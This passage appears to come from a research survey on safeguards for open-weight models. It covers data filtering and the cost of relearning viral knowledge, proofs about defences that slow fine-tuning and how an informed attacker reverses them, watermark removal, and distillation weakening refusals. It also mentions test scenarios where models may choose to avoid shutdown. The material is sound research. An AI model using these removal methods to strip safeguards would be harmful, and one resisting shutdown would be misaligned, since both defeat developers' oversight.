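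They then fine-tuned the models on viral sequences until they matched unfiltered models of the same size. These are the compute requirements and dollar costs for the broadest filter, measured on the viral proteins that took longest to recover. An exaFLOP is 10¹⁸ calculations, and the dollar figures are based on a price of $4 an hour for an H100 chip.

| Weights | Computing needed (exaFLOPs) | Approximate cost |
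|---|---|---|
| 8 million and 35 million | Under 0.04 | Under $0.15 |
| 150 million | 0.29–0.44 | $1–1.50 |
| 650 million | 4.1–4.6 | $14–15 |
| 3 billion | 14–24 | $47–79 |

The compute needed rises steeply with model size, but almost anyone who knows how to run the training could obtain enough for even the most demanding case. The sequences that matter most for safety also took the least compute to recover. In the 650-million-weight model, recovering proteins from especially dangerous pathogens took 1.2 to 1.7 exaFLOPs, and recovering those from influenza A and other viruses that infect humans took at most 0.6.

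Damage to viral prediction grew much more slowly than the number of entries filtered out. In the model with 650 million weights, the broadest filter removed 42 times as many entries as the narrowest but did only about 1.6 times as much damage.

Permitted data can also fill part of the gap. Maiwald and colleagues fine-tuned the filtered 3-billion-weight model on laboratory measurements of *non-viral* proteins, and its predictions about mutations in viral proteins improved enough to close 63% of the original gap with the unfiltered model. The unfiltered model also improved with the same training and stayed ahead. Some of the missing skill evidently depended on general principles that the model could learn from the permitted data. An isolated fact about a virus is less likely to be recoverable this way.

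It isn't clear how much training far larger models would need to recover the missing knowledge. Relative to the length of pretraining, recovering the viral sequences took more training as protein models grew, while Rathi and Radford found that relearning medicine took less as language models grew.

### What filtering can't supply

Filtering pretraining data can keep a model from learning how to culture a virus, but it can't teach honesty or refusal. A model doesn't become truthful just by never reading about lies, and someone has to show it which requests to decline.

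Removing harmful examples from pretraining data can even make a model less safe. *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (Sam, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) compared models with 1.7 billion weights. One was trained only on safe text. The others were also trained on examples of refusals and harmful material rewritten to explain the danger, starting at different points in pretraining. Before any further training, the model trained only on safe text was the least safe. Introducing the extra material a fifth of the way through pretraining was among the better choices, including after harmless fine-tuning on maths problems.

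O'Brien and colleagues suggest that their own results differ from these because a technical fact is precise and appears in few documents, so a filter can remove nearly all of its sources. In their view, rudeness or a willingness to help with a crime doesn't depend on any particular document, and a model may need some understanding of harmful behaviour to avoid it.

Filtering may still make refusal easier to teach after pretraining. Rathi and Radford trained their models to decline medical questions and answer ordinary ones. The model with the stricter token filter declined medical questions about twice as often as the unfiltered model, with no noticeable drop in how often it answered ordinary ones. It probably learned to recognise words that were rare in its training data. This signal is too crude for a developer to rely on to allow one medical subject and refuse another, since the filtered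 models were poor at telling neurology from infectious disease.

### Do values taught in pretraining last?

Developers can also pretrain a model on text that shows the behaviour they want. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) did this with models of 6.9 billion weights. About 1% of the training text consisted of invented stories, articles and papers in which an AI system is tempted to do something, such as avoid shutdown, but behaves well. The researchers tested the models on similar situations, each with two possible actions.

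| Pretraining | Bad choices |
|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 45% |
| Discussion of AI filtered out | 31% |
| Examples of good behaviour added | 9% |

The good examples also reduced bad choices on questions with no matching stories, from 40% to 6%. All the models then received the same training on about 2 million conversations and 270,000 comparisons of better and worse answers. After this, when instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on the good examples still chose badly 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the ordinary model.

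This shows that the effect can last, but the later training did little that could weaken it. Its safety examples were mainly about misuse and toxic language, so they were rarely relevant to the situations in the test. Picking one of two written options is also much easier than behaving well during a long task.

In *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026) separated values from refusal more directly. They inserted short first-person comments, based on a written set of principles, into about a tenth of the pretraining documents. Some of their 3-billion-parameter models were trained on these comments from the start, and others only near the end. After the usual chat training, they fine-tuned all the models on 60,000 chemistry examples.

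Every model became worse at following the principles, but those that had seen the comments from the start still followed them better than the others. Refusal declined much more: the success rate of one set of harmful requests rose from about 2% to between 20% and 60%, and early training gave no clear protection. Mixing 3,000 safety examples into the chemistry data kept the rate near 2% for every model.

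Other results also suggest that what models learn early in training fades more slowly. *Alignment midtraining for animals* cites work from 2025 in which further fine-tuning quickly erased behaviour learned in fine-tuning, while behaviour learned in pretraining was far more robust. In *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (2026), a 32-billion-parameter model trained on text about its intended values and then on examples lost much less of the behaviour during later harmless training than one trained only on the examples. That comparison used a single training run.

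Later training can also have this effect. *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (2026) describes a model rewarded for beneficial behaviour after pretraining. After fine-tuning on harmful data, the model's score on one broad test of alignment fell by 0.08, compared with 0.36 for the version without the reinforcement learning. The evidence is preliminary, and a large amount of reinforcement learning might have helped regardless of the behaviour it rewarded.

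Results differ when new training data contradict the value. In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) trained a model with about 110 billion weights on 190 million tokens of documents about a fictional charter for assigning ships' crews. They did this between pretraining and chat training, a stage called midtraining. They then fine-tuned the model on 8,192 examples in which following the charter and choosing the cheapest crew led to the same decision. When the two later conflicted, the model followed the charter 90% of the time.

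Replacing 164 of the examples, or 2%, with ones that put cost before the charter reduced that figure to 13%. The reverse experiment, with a model taught to minimise cost, produced a smaller drop, from 92% to 46%. Like secret triggers, these values seem to have lasted only while the data contained no conflicting examples.

Companies' own experiments with longer training have had conflicting results. Baines and colleagues cite work at Anthropic in which the benefits of training on documents about a model's principles survived reinforcement learning, and work at OpenAI in which the effects of midtraining tended to disappear when the model learned to reason at length.

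A developer could easily miss a reversal like the one Baines and colleagues produced. The model now usually chose the cheapest crew, but in ordinary conversation it still showed knowledge of the charter and endorsed it about as often as before.

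## What has been proved about removal?

Unlike tests, a proof can cover every attack of a given kind, including those nobody has tried. But each proof holds only for opponents with particular knowledge and limits, and real opponents may differ.

### Why sharper curvature slows training

In February 2026, Rosati and colleagues proved two results about defences that slow fine-tuning. First, a developer can rewrite a model's weights so that its outputs stay the same but ordinary training becomes extremely slow. Second, an attacker who understands the defence can restore fast training by making the model larger. The first result assumes that the attacker trains the weights as released and that the error varies smoothly with the weights.

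The gradient shows which way is downhill from the model's current weights, but the slope changes as the weights move. The faster it changes (the *curvature*), the shorter the distance over which the gradient is a reliable guide, and the smaller each update has to be. If L is the greatest curvature in any direction, a standard safe learning rate is

η = 1/L

Suppose a model had only two weights, a and b, and its error was

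E = ½(La² + b²)

The attacker wants to reduce b from 1 to 0.1, while a is already close to its best value of 0. Each update multiplies b by 1 − η. With L at 10, the learning rate is 0.1 and the attack takes 22 updates. If the developer raises L to 1,000, the learning rate falls to 0.001 and the same attack takes 2,302 updates, although the slope for b hasn't changed. Keeping the old learning rate doesn't help, because each update would then multiply a by −99, and an initial error of 0.001 in a would grow to about 970 in three updates.

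Real models have many more weights, but the pattern is similar. Let D be the distance from the starting weights to a solution. For smooth error functions in general, the number of updates that guarantees a gradient no larger than ε is

k = L²D²/ε²

In the most favourable case, where the error is shaped like a bowl and the attacker uses the best method of this type, the number that guarantees an error within ε of the minimum is

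k = D√(2L/ε) − 1

Making L a hundred times as large multiplies the first number by 10,000 and the second by about ten. Both formulas give a number of updates that is certain to be enough, so an attack on a particular model may need fewer.

A defender could also try to increase D, but a pretrained model is usually close to a solution for any new task, and methods designed to push it further away haven't worked. Bad solutions that could trap the training are rare in large networks, hard to find, and easy to escape with a little random noise, so curvature is the defender's remaining option.

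### Spectral deformation and its limit

Rosati and colleagues raise the curvature with *spectral deformation*, or SpecDef, which greatly enlarges the top singular values of a few weight matrices so that they stretch some directions much more. The slope for one layer depends on the weights in the layers around it, so enlarging one matrix's singular values makes the slopes of neighbouring layers change more sharply. They prove a lower bound on the curvature that rises in proportion to the stretching, unless the neighbouring layers happen not to use the stretched directions.

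To keep the outputs the same, SpecDef adds a layer that shrinks those directions by the same factor. For example, a model might multiply its input by two weights, u and v, both equal to 1. Changing u to 1,000 and v to 0.001 leaves every output the same, but adding 0.001 to v now doubles the output instead of changing it by 0.1%. For an input of 1 and a squared error, the curvature near the solution rises from 2 to about a million, and 1/L falls from 0.5 to about 0.000001. Rounding can cancel updates that small.

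In the experiments, the researchers stretched 25 directions in each of five layers of an unlearned Llama 3.1 8B by a factor of 10,000. At all five learning rates tested, fine-tuning broke the model within about 13 steps on average, and its score on the WMDP biology questions stayed near 20%. Before fine-tuning, even stretching by a factor of a billion changed the model's scores on MMLU and three other exams by no more than one point.

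A factor that is too small can help the attacker. At the lowest learning rate, a factor of 1,000 cut the number of steps a LoRA attack needed to reach its target on a 20-billion-weight version of gpt-oss from 580 to 16, though with some damage to the model. The method also blocks harmless fine-tuning as thoroughly as harmful fine-tuning, which violates one of the four requirements that Rosati's earlier team set for such defences.

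The second theorem sets the limit. It assumes that the model's inputs are bounded and that the parts of the network between the weight matrices don't amplify signals much. Under those conditions, a developer can raise curvature without limit only by changing the weight matrices, and an attacker who knows this can reverse the effect. If M is the largest stretching factor in the model, making the model k times as large reduces it to

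M^(1/k)

Doubling the model's size reduces a factor of a million to 1,000, and tripling it reduces the factor to 100. To keep the factor at 1,000 after tripling, a developer would have to start with a billion. The model size an attacker needs to reach a given factor therefore grows in proportion to the number of digits in M.

Rosati and colleagues tried this on a small model with 360 million weights. Reversing the strongest deformation left the attacker with a model of about 5 billion weights, which needed 9.3 GB of memory instead of 1.6 GB and took 7.5 seconds per training step instead of 2.7. A similar increase on a much larger model would stop most hobbyists, but not a government. Rosati and colleagues conclude that no method that works by controlling training speed can secure a model against a skilled, well-funded attacker.

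### A model with no information can still learn quickly

Pretraining filtering removes knowledge instead of slowing its return, but the absence of information can't by itself guarantee slow relearning. Rosati, Carbo and colleagues proved this in October 2026 in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*.

They define resistance as the number of updates an attack needs to bring the model's average error on the attacker's data down to a target, ε:

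τ = the smallest t for which E[L(θₜ)] ≤ ε

Here θₜ is the model's weights after t updates, and E averages over any randomness in the attack. To certify resistance, a developer would measure a property of the released model and calculate from it a minimum value of τ that holds for every attack in a stated family. Rosati and colleagues considered *mutual information*, which measures how much one variable reveals about another and is zero if the two are independent. Their theorem covers the mutual information between the weights and excluded training data, and between the model's internal representation and the correct answers. Even if either quantity is zero, that can't guarantee a minimum τ of more than one update against a family of attacks that includes ordinary gradient descent.

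One weight is enough to prove it. Let the input x be either 1 or −1, and let the correct answer be x itself. The model's output is ax, and the developer releases it with a = 0. It outputs 0 whatever the question, so its output contains no information about the answer. The error is

½(a − 1)²

and its gradient at a = 0 is −1. With a learning rate of 1, a single update moves a to 1, and the model answers every question correctly.

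The model learned so quickly because the input already contained everything the task required, and training only had to make the model use it. A filtered language model may also learn a forbidden subject quickly if permitted texts have taught it relevant concepts. In the protein experiments, for instance, training on non-viral measurements closed much of the gap in predictions about viruses.

A small change to the example gives the opposite result. Suppose the output is abx. If the model is released with a = 0 and b = 1, it can again learn the task in one update. If both weights are 0, the output is the same, but the gradient is zero, so gradient descent never changes the weights. A test of the released model's outputs couldn't distinguish these two versions, even though this attack works only on the first.

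The same paper also proves that relearning can slow down even when the information remains. A one-weight model starts at 0 and trains at a learning rate of 0.5 on one harmful example, whose answer is 1 or −1, and on safe examples, whose answer is always 0. If the harmful example comes last, the weight ends at 0.5 or −0.5. If ten safe examples follow it, the weight ends at about 0.0005 or −0.0005. The weight contains the same information in both cases, because its sign still reveals the harmful answer. But with a learning rate of 0.1 and a target error of 0.01, an attacker needs 12 updates to relearn the answer in the first case and 19 in the second.

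Rosati and colleagues then rewrote some of the weights in the strongly filtered and unfiltered models from *Deep Ignorance*, in a way that changes how training proceeds but leaves the outputs unchanged. They fine-tuned each version on biology questions for 293 updates.

| Model | Accuracy on training questions | Accuracy on new questions |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 68.9% | 60.0% |
| Filtered | 58.5% | 45.3% |
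| Filtered, rewritten to learn faster | 69.3% | 54.0% |
| Unfiltered, rewritten to learn more slowly | 61.5% | 42.7% |

Rosati and colleagues call the filtered model's resistance an artefact of the particular way its weights were written. Their figures only partly support this. Rewriting the weights closed the gap on the training questions, but the filtered model remained six points behind on new ones, and the averages come from three short runs. O'Brien's team had used a different and much longer attack, fine-tuning the models on documents for about 10,000 steps. Still, anyone who measures resistance by counting updates now has to consider whether an attacker could easily rewrite the weights first.

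### Hiding the way back to the original weights

The main positive theorem about open-weight watermarks assumes that the remover doesn't know what the weights were before the developer added the watermark. The remover may know roughly how large the change was, but not its direction. Under this assumption, Christ, Gunn and colleagues (2024) proved in *Provably Robust Watermarks for Open-Source Language Models* that nobody can remove their watermark, called Unremovable in the earlier comparison, without badly damaging the model. The theorem measures damage as distance from the original weights.

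The output layer has one number for each token, called its *bias*, which makes the token more or less likely. The developer adds a random amount to every bias, drawn from a normal distribution with standard deviation ε. Let w be the original list of n biases, Δ the secret additions and z the biases of a suspect model. To detect the watermark from the weights, the owner mainly checks whether

(z − w) · Δ ≥ τε²n

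where τ is now a threshold between 0 and 1. In an unaltered copy, z − w equals Δ, and the left side is about ε²n. The remover has to reduce it by moving the biases in the direction opposite to Δ, over a distance comparable to the length of Δ, which is about ε√n.

Someone who has the original biases can simply restore them. Without them, the remover is guessing at one direction among n dimensions, and a blind move of length r covers only about r/√n in any particular direction. Removal therefore requires a move nearly √n times as long as the one that added the watermark. With a vocabulary of 40,000 tokens, √n is 200. (The exact bound is somewhat smaller, and it describes how the distance grows with n without giving a precise figure.)

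Detection from text needs the further assumptions that the remover changes only the biases and that the text contains enough different tokens and enough places where the model had several reasonable choices. Christ and colleagues argue that someone who removed the watermark by changing other weights could use the resulting model to work out suitable biases, but they leave the proof to later research.

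One test of the watermark added random noise to the biases of OPT 6.7B, an older language model. When the noise was twice as large as a strong watermark, text quality fell to zero out of 100, compared with about 60 for the unmarked model, but the detector still caught at least half the texts. Quantization is a similar change, also made without knowledge of the watermark, and it barely affected the watermark in the *OpenStamp* tests.

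Fine-tuning on ordinary text can move the biases back towards their original values, so it isn't blind. It also changes weights that the text theorem requires the remover to leave alone. This probably explains why a watermark that had been proved unremovable faded so quickly in the fine-tuning tests by Gloaguen and colleagues.

The guarantee can also be weak for short texts. In one form of the bound, the chance of missing a marked text is at most

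exp(−ε⁴T)

where T is the number of different tokens. With ε at 0.3 and 100 different tokens, the bound allows a miss rate of 44%, and most of the passages in the experiments had fewer than 100.

### Can anyone watermark text permanently?

A watermark can be removed from a model's text even if it stays in the weights. Zhang, Edelman and colleagues (2023) proved in *Watermarks in the Sand* that an opponent can remove any watermark from a model's output without reducing its quality, under two main assumptions. The first is that the opponent can judge whether one answer is at least as good as another. The second is that the opponent can make small random changes that often preserve quality and can lead, step by step, from any good answer to any other. The opponent doesn't need to know the secret key, the model's weights or which watermarking method was used.

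The proof starts from the false positive rate. If a detector seldom flags unmarked text, then for any given key, marked answers can make up only a small share of all the good answers to a question. Someone who keeps making random changes, and rejects those that lower the quality, eventually reaches an answer that no longer depends on where they started. Since it no longer depends on the secret key either, the detector will flag it no more often than other unmarked text. If p is the false positive rate, the simplest version of the theorem gives a chance of success of about

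(1 − p)/2

or 45% when p is 10%. The division by two appears because this version considers only starting answers of at least median quality. Extending the assumption to weaker answers brings the chance close to 1 − p.

The final answer need not have the same meaning as the first. A student who wants to hide the use of a model needs only another essay that would get the same grade. Zhang and colleagues accept that their assumptions fail when a question has just one acceptable answer, but a watermark is impossible there too. Both the watermark and the opponent depend on there being many good answers to choose from.

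The theorem doesn't show how many changes real text would need. In *Sandcastles in the Storm*, Harel-Canada, Erol and colleagues (2025) tested this by altering texts between 100 and 1,000 times and asking language models which of two original texts each result came from. In all 4,555 tests, one of the models identified the correct original, so the texts never became independent of their starting points. Automated judges of quality were also unreliable, and the best scored 77% on a measure that combines missed and false alarms. Across three watermarks and seven ways of altering the text, the attacks succeeded 26% of the time on average, and about 10% after human reviewers rejected the texts that got worse.

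These averages understate the risk, because an opponent can choose the method that works best. After human review, the best method succeeded 49% of the time against one watermark, 23% against the red-green watermark and 18% against the third, though reviewers read at most 20 texts for each combination. Defeating the origin test is also harder than removing a watermark, because an essay can keep its subject and argument after the pattern in its word choice is gone. In one set of attacks, 75% of the texts lost their watermark before human review, but the models could still trace every text to its source.

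Harel-Canada and colleagues also doubt that small changes can connect all good answers without producing bad ones along the way. Turning *Star Wars* into *The Lord of the Rings* sentence by sentence, for example, would probably produce a lot of bad stories. This is a fair objection to the theorem's assumption, but removing a watermark wouldn't require going that far if an unmarked version of *Star Wars* were only a few changes away. Harel-Canada and colleagues acknowledge that more reliable judges could make the attack practical.

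Other proofs avoid the impossibility result by limiting how much the attacker may change. *Unforgeable Watermarks for Language Models via Robust Signatures* (2026) defines robustness only for text that still contains a long enough passage close to something the model wrote. For images, *Provably Secure Diffusion Watermarking Against Removal Adversaries with Batched Detector Access* (2026) compares an attacker who can make changes up to a fixed size with someone who adds random noise √2 times as large. The attacker's chance of removing the watermark is at most negligibly higher, even with some access to the detector.

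### What the proofs exclude and what they leave open

The theorems look contradictory mainly because they describe different opponents.

| Result | Concerns | What the opponent knows or has | Loss of quality allowed | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spectral deformation | Weights | Ordinary training methods, no countermeasure | A wrecked model counts as a failed attack | Training can be made extremely slow |
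| Limit on spectral deformation | Weights | Understands the defence and can train a larger model | None needed to undo the defence | Fast training returns |
| Information removal | Weights | The missing data and gradient descent | None in the one-update example | No guaranteed minimum above one update |
| Christ and colleagues | Weights, and text under extra assumptions | The marked weights, but not the direction of the original | Limited distance from the original weights | The watermark remains |
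| Zhang and colleagues | Text | A reliable judge of quality and a source of small changes | None | The watermark can be removed |

The proofs show that slowing down training is not enough to stop an informed attacker with a large budget, and that mutual information at release cannot alone certify a safeguard as tamper-resistant. They don't show that filtering is useless or that every filtered model relearns quickly. A guarantee would need assumptions about the attacker as well as the model, such as which training methods the attacker can use and whether they can rewrite the weights before training. Slowing down training could still protect a model from accidental loss of its safeguards, if researchers can find a way to do it without hindering harmless fine-tuning. For stronger security, Rosati and colleagues suggest exploring encryption and hardware that checks what is running on it, though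 such controls would restrict what people can do with an open-weight model.

We can't expect one text watermarking method to work against every patient opponent with a good way to judge quality. Watermarks may still help a teacher catch students who copy an answer or edit it lightly, and a company can use them to keep its model's output out of its own training data. Christ's theorem supports a narrower hope for marks in the weights, which can withstand blind changes as long as the developer never releases the original and the remover can't learn about it some other way.

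No comparable theorem exists for the secret triggers used as ownership marks. *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (2026) asks whether a network of limited size could match the original on all ordinary inputs but give a different answer to at least one trigger. It proves an upper limit on how hard this is to decide when the weights are fractions of limited length. An owner would need a lower limit on how hard such a network is to find, or a proof that none exists. The question also leaves out attackers who make small changes to the existing weights, which the paper considers the more realistic threat.

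## What carries over when a model is distilled?

Fine-tuning, pruning and merging all start from the original model's weights, but a distilled student has its own weights and can acquire only what it learns from the teacher's outputs. Because distillation doesn't require the teacher's weights, it is the main way to copy a model that is available only as a paid service. *Watermark Basins* (Chang, Elsahar et al., 2026) notes that providers have documented people collecting models' reasoning on a large scale to train competitors, often spreading their requests across many accounts.

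### How marked text leaves a trace

A model trained on watermarked text can pick up a faint version of the watermark, an effect researchers call *radioactivity*. In *Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive*, Sander, Fernandez and colleagues (2024) had the chat version of Llama 2 7B write about 100,000 instructions with answers, using a red-green watermark whose token lists depended on the two preceding tokens. They trained Llama 1 7B on mixtures of this text and unmarked text. The watermark otherwise had little effect on what Llama 1 learned.

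The ordinary watermark detector works poorly on the student's answers. The green list after one pair of tokens is unrelated to the list after another, so the student learns to prefer green tokens only after pairs that appeared in its training text. An owner with access to the student's weights can recreate those pairs by feeding it marked text from the teacher, then check whether the tokens it predicts are green.

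The owner can detect even a tiny bias by checking enough tokens. If a quarter of the vocabulary is green, a student whose green share is 25.5% would produce only one extra green token, on average, in a 200-token answer, but 1,125 extra in 225,000 predictions. An unmarked model would average 56,250 green tokens over that many predictions, with a standard deviation of about 205. The student's total would be about 5.5 standard deviations higher, which an unmarked model would reach only about once in 50 million tests.

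The amount of marked text needed depends on what the owner can see. The last column gives the probability that a model never trained on the marked text would produce a result at least as strong.

| What the owner has | Marked share of the training text | Probability by chance |
|---|---|---|
| The student's weights and a record of the text it trained on | 1% | Below 10⁻³⁰ |
| The student's answers and that record | 1% | Below 10⁻¹⁰ |
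| The student's weights only | 5% | Below 10⁻⁵ |
| The student's answers only | 10% | About 10⁻⁵ |

These probabilities are valid only if the test counts each combination of tokens once and ignores combinations that the student could have copied from the prompt. Without those rules, the test on answers falsely detected the watermark in models that had never been trained on watermarked text, with an average probability below 10⁻³⁰.

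A watermark is also easier to detect in the student when its lists depend on fewer preceding tokens. When all the training text was marked and the owner had only the student's answers, the average p-value was about 10⁻⁴⁴ for one preceding token, 10⁻¹⁰ for two and 0.04 for four. Longer contexts make a watermark harder for outsiders to work out, but each context appears less often in the training text, so the student learns less about it.

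### Can later training remove the trace?

Sander and colleagues took one student whose original training text was 10% marked and fine-tuned it again on text written by people. The probability of getting such a result by chance rose from about 10⁻¹⁵ to 10⁻⁸, so the evidence was much weaker but still strong. The test used the student's weights, which a competitor is unlikely to provide.

Chang and colleagues developed a more sensitive test that needs only answers:

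1. The owner asks the suspect model about 1,900 new questions on the subject it may have learned from the teacher.
2. For each answer, the software calculates how a fixed outside model's weights would have to change to make that answer more likely. It averages these gradients.
3. It does the same for text from the teacher, marked with the real key and with 999 decoy keys.
4. It removes the directions that unmarked models have in common, then ranks the keys by how closely their gradients line up with the suspect's.

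The probability of a result at least this good by chance is

p = (1 + number of decoys that score at least as high as the real key) / 1,000

so the strongest possible result is 0.001, when the real key ranks first. The team trained 1,200 students on mathematical reasoning for each version of the watermark. At a 0.1% false positive rate, the new test caught 79% of them when the watermark depended on one preceding token and 45% when it depended on three. Token counting caught 29% and 1.3%. Most of the students that the new test missed had also failed to learn much mathematics.

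The table shows results for the one-token watermark after further training on unmarked data, at a 1% false positive rate. The last column assumes the owner has the student's weights and the texts used to distil it.

| Further training | New test, answers only | Token counting, answers only | Test with weights and texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on general reasoning | 1% | 15% | 82% |
| Fine-tuning on multilingual mathematics | 16% | 34% | 97% |
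| Reinforcement learning on mathematics | 100% | 42% | 100% |

The new test failed almost completely after ordinary fine-tuning, and the older method did better. The watermark was still in the weights, but few owners could prove it. Even an owner with the weights and texts would detect it only 52% of the time after fine-tuning on general reasoning, at a 0.1% false positive rate. Rewriting the teacher's text before distillation similarly hid the watermark from tests of the student's answers but left a trace in its weights. Quantizing to 8 bits and pruning a tenth of the weights made little difference.

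The new test also needs a lot of marked text. With the three-token watermark, it did no better than chance when at most 10% of the 1,900 training examples were marked, and it passed 90% detection only when three quarters were. It works best on the subject the student learned from the teacher. Students distilled on mathematics showed almost no sign of the watermark in answers about programming or in ordinary conversation.

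Someone distilling a model is unlikely to notice the watermark from the student's performance. In *TextSeal* (2026), students gained 10 to 15 points on a mathematics test whether or not the teacher's reasoning was marked. Chang and colleagues report that Anthropic has watermarked text from Claude models released since August 2026, so some students are probably already learning from marked text.

A student can pick up a trace of its teacher without ever seeing the teacher's text. In some forms of distillation, the student writes its own answers and the teacher only scores them. In *Radioactive Feedback*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) had the teacher secretly favour certain habits, such as a particular quotation style or solving a geometry problem with coordinates. The teacher raised or lowered the score of an acceptable answer by 5% of the scale, depending on which habit the answer showed,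 so two answers whose ordinary scores differed by more than 10% of the scale kept their order. In tests of one habit at a time, students trained on the altered scores used the favoured option between 6 and 65 percentage points more often than students trained on ordinary scores, with little change in accuracy. In the two settings used to test detection, a check of the students' answers identified all eight students trained on altered scores and flagged none of 40 models from other families that had not been.

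### A fingerprint in ordinary answers

PROSE applies the same idea to ownership. The owner gives the model a habit that appears whenever someone asks about a chosen subject, so no secret trigger is needed. In *The Shape of Ownership*, Sun, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained models to end their answers to maths problems with sentences built on one of four private patterns. The patterns specify how the parts of a sentence relate to one another, such as a calculation leading to a result, so the words and numbers can vary. The training set had 500 of these answers and 500 ordinary instructions.

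To check a suspect model, the owner asks 100 new maths questions and counts the answers that fit a pattern. None of the 100 answers from each of three unmarked models did. With no matches in 100 answers, the true rate for a model could still be as high as 2.95%, at 95% confidence. To keep the chance of wrongly accusing a model below one in 1,000, the owner needs at least

100 × 0.0295 + √(50 × ln 1,000) ≈ 21.5

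matches, or 22. The calculation assumes that the matches are roughly independent.

Sun and colleagues then distilled a fingerprinted Qwen2.5 3B. They trained each student on 1,000 of the teacher's answers, varying how many were to maths problems and how many were to general instructions. The student trained on no maths answers didn't inherit the fingerprint. With 50 maths answers, or 5% of the data, 57 of the student's 100 answers fitted a fingerprint pattern. At higher shares, about 90 did.

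Five competing fingerprints failed at every share of maths data, including instructional fingerprints and CTCC, which rely on triggers. Someone distilling a model doesn't know the trigger, so the teacher never produces the secret answer for the student to copy. A trigger's rarity protects it from ordinary fine-tuning but also keeps it out of the student. The fifth method was a red-green watermark limited to maths. Its failure doesn't contradict the work on radioactivity, because the owner looked for it by running an ordinary watermark test on the student's answers, a method Sander's team had already found to be weak.

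PROSE's inventors ran the tests themselves, and their distillation tests used only one small model. The maths questions used for distillation came from the same collection as the owner's, which probably made the habit easier to pass on. An opponent who worked out the patterns could remove them from the teacher's answers before training, but the experiments didn't test this.

### Whose refusals does the student learn?

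A safer teacher doesn't necessarily produce a safer student. Most students start as chat models that already refuse some requests, and distillation can weaken those refusals just as harmless fine-tuning does. In *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment*, Budathoki, Dhakal and colleagues (2026) trained three small chat models on harmless instructions from the Dolly dataset, using the dataset's written answers and the token probabilities of a larger model from the same family. The share of HarmBench attacks that succeeded rose from 12% to 40% for Llama 3.2 3B, from 12% to 20% for Gemma 2 2B and from 18% to 31% for Qwen2.5 3B. Fine-tuning on the same data without a teacher raised the rates to 23%, 13% and 32%, so having a teacher gave no clear protection.

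The amount of damage depended on formatting. Chat models normally receive text with special markers that separate the user's words from the model's. The team trained students using every combination of this chat format and plain text for the teacher and student, then tested them all in chat format. The table shows the share of harmful requests that succeeded, with SORRY-Bench as the second test.

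| Student's format | Teacher's format | Llama, HarmBench | Gemma, SORRY-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before distillation | | 12% | 16% |
| Plain | Plain | 30% | 19% |
| Plain | Chat | 11% | 17% |
| Chat | Plain | 13% | 18% |
| Chat | Chat | 40% | 51% |

Budathoki and colleagues conclude that the student's format is the main cause. These figures don't support that very well, since using the chat format for the student alone did little harm and the worst results came when both models used it. Students with mismatched formats may have learned less from their teachers.

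Developers can also distil safety deliberately. In *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains*, Pathmanathan and Huang (2026) gave reasoning models a written safety policy and had them reason about harmful and harmless requests. They then trained six smaller chat models on the reasoning and answers, without showing them the policy. Larger reasoning models gave safer answers, but the chat models trained on their outputs weren't consistently safer.

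The student's starting model seems to explain part of the remaining risk. A student's unsafe answers tended to be closer than its safe ones to what it would have written before distillation, as measured by token probabilities and internal activity. When the researchers generated eight answers to each request and kept the one least like the original model's, attack success rates fell by 28% to 35% on three tests. Choosing one of the eight at random made almost no difference. Keeping the least similar answer also reduced scores on two tests of general ability by 8% and 11%, so the method rejected some useful answers.

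*Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety* (2026) found that both the training examples and the choice of student affected safety after distillation. Training on a teacher's refusals made Gemma 2 2B, Qwen3 8B and Llama 3 8B easier to attack. When the researchers kept only simple refusals, attacks on Qwen and Llama succeeded less often than before training, by about 2 and 7 percentage points, but attacks on Gemma still succeeded 7 points more often.

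The data can have similar effects on different students. DeepSeek used the same teacher for two of its distilled reasoning models, one built on Llama and the other on Qwen. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025) found that refusal patterns in the Llama version also appeared in the Qwen version. Whether the Llama version refused often depended on the first sentence of its reasoning. The researchers suggest that a student may learn to produce text that looks like careful reasoning but doesn't fully function as it.

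Training on safety data from an unrelated model can also make a model safer, but it can weaken reasoning. *ThinkSafe* (2026) trained Qwen3 1.7B and DeepSeek's 1.5B distilled model on safety data from each other. The DeepSeek model's average rate of harmful answers fell by 14 points, while Qwen's reasoning score fell by 23 points.

A student can also learn only part of a teacher's caution. In *SafeSteer* (2026), the teacher refused nearly every request, including harmless ones. The distillation method targeted only part of the teacher's behaviour, and it made students safer without making them refuse harmless requests. Together, these results suggest that a student learns to refuse in the situations its training data cover, and elsewhere largely keeps the behaviour of its starting model.

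### Traits that pass through unrelated data

A student sometimes picks up a trait from training data that contain no reference to it. In experiments that Cloud and colleagues first published in 2025, for example, a teacher instructed to love cats continued number sequences, and a student trained on those numbers became more likely to name cats as its favourite animal. The researchers called this *subliminal learning*. According to *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026), they found it reliably in GPT-4o and the GPT-4.1 models, and also in Qwen2.5 7B. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) adds that hidden triggers and some abilities have passed to students in the same way.

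In the original experiments, the trait passed only when teacher and student started from the same model. A small example shows why this could matter. Suppose a model has two weights, a and b, both 0. Its answer to a number question is a + b, and its fondness for cats is a. Training the teacher to love cats changes a to 1, so its answer to the number question also becomes 1. A student that starts with the original weights learns to copy that answer by minimising

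½(a + b − 1)²

The gradient is −1 for both weights. With a learning rate of 0.5, one update moves each of them to 0.5. The student now gives the teacher's answer, and its fondness for cats has risen from 0 to 0.5. In a different model, fondness for cats might depend on a third weight that does not affect answers to number questions. That student could learn the same answer with no change in its fondness for cats.

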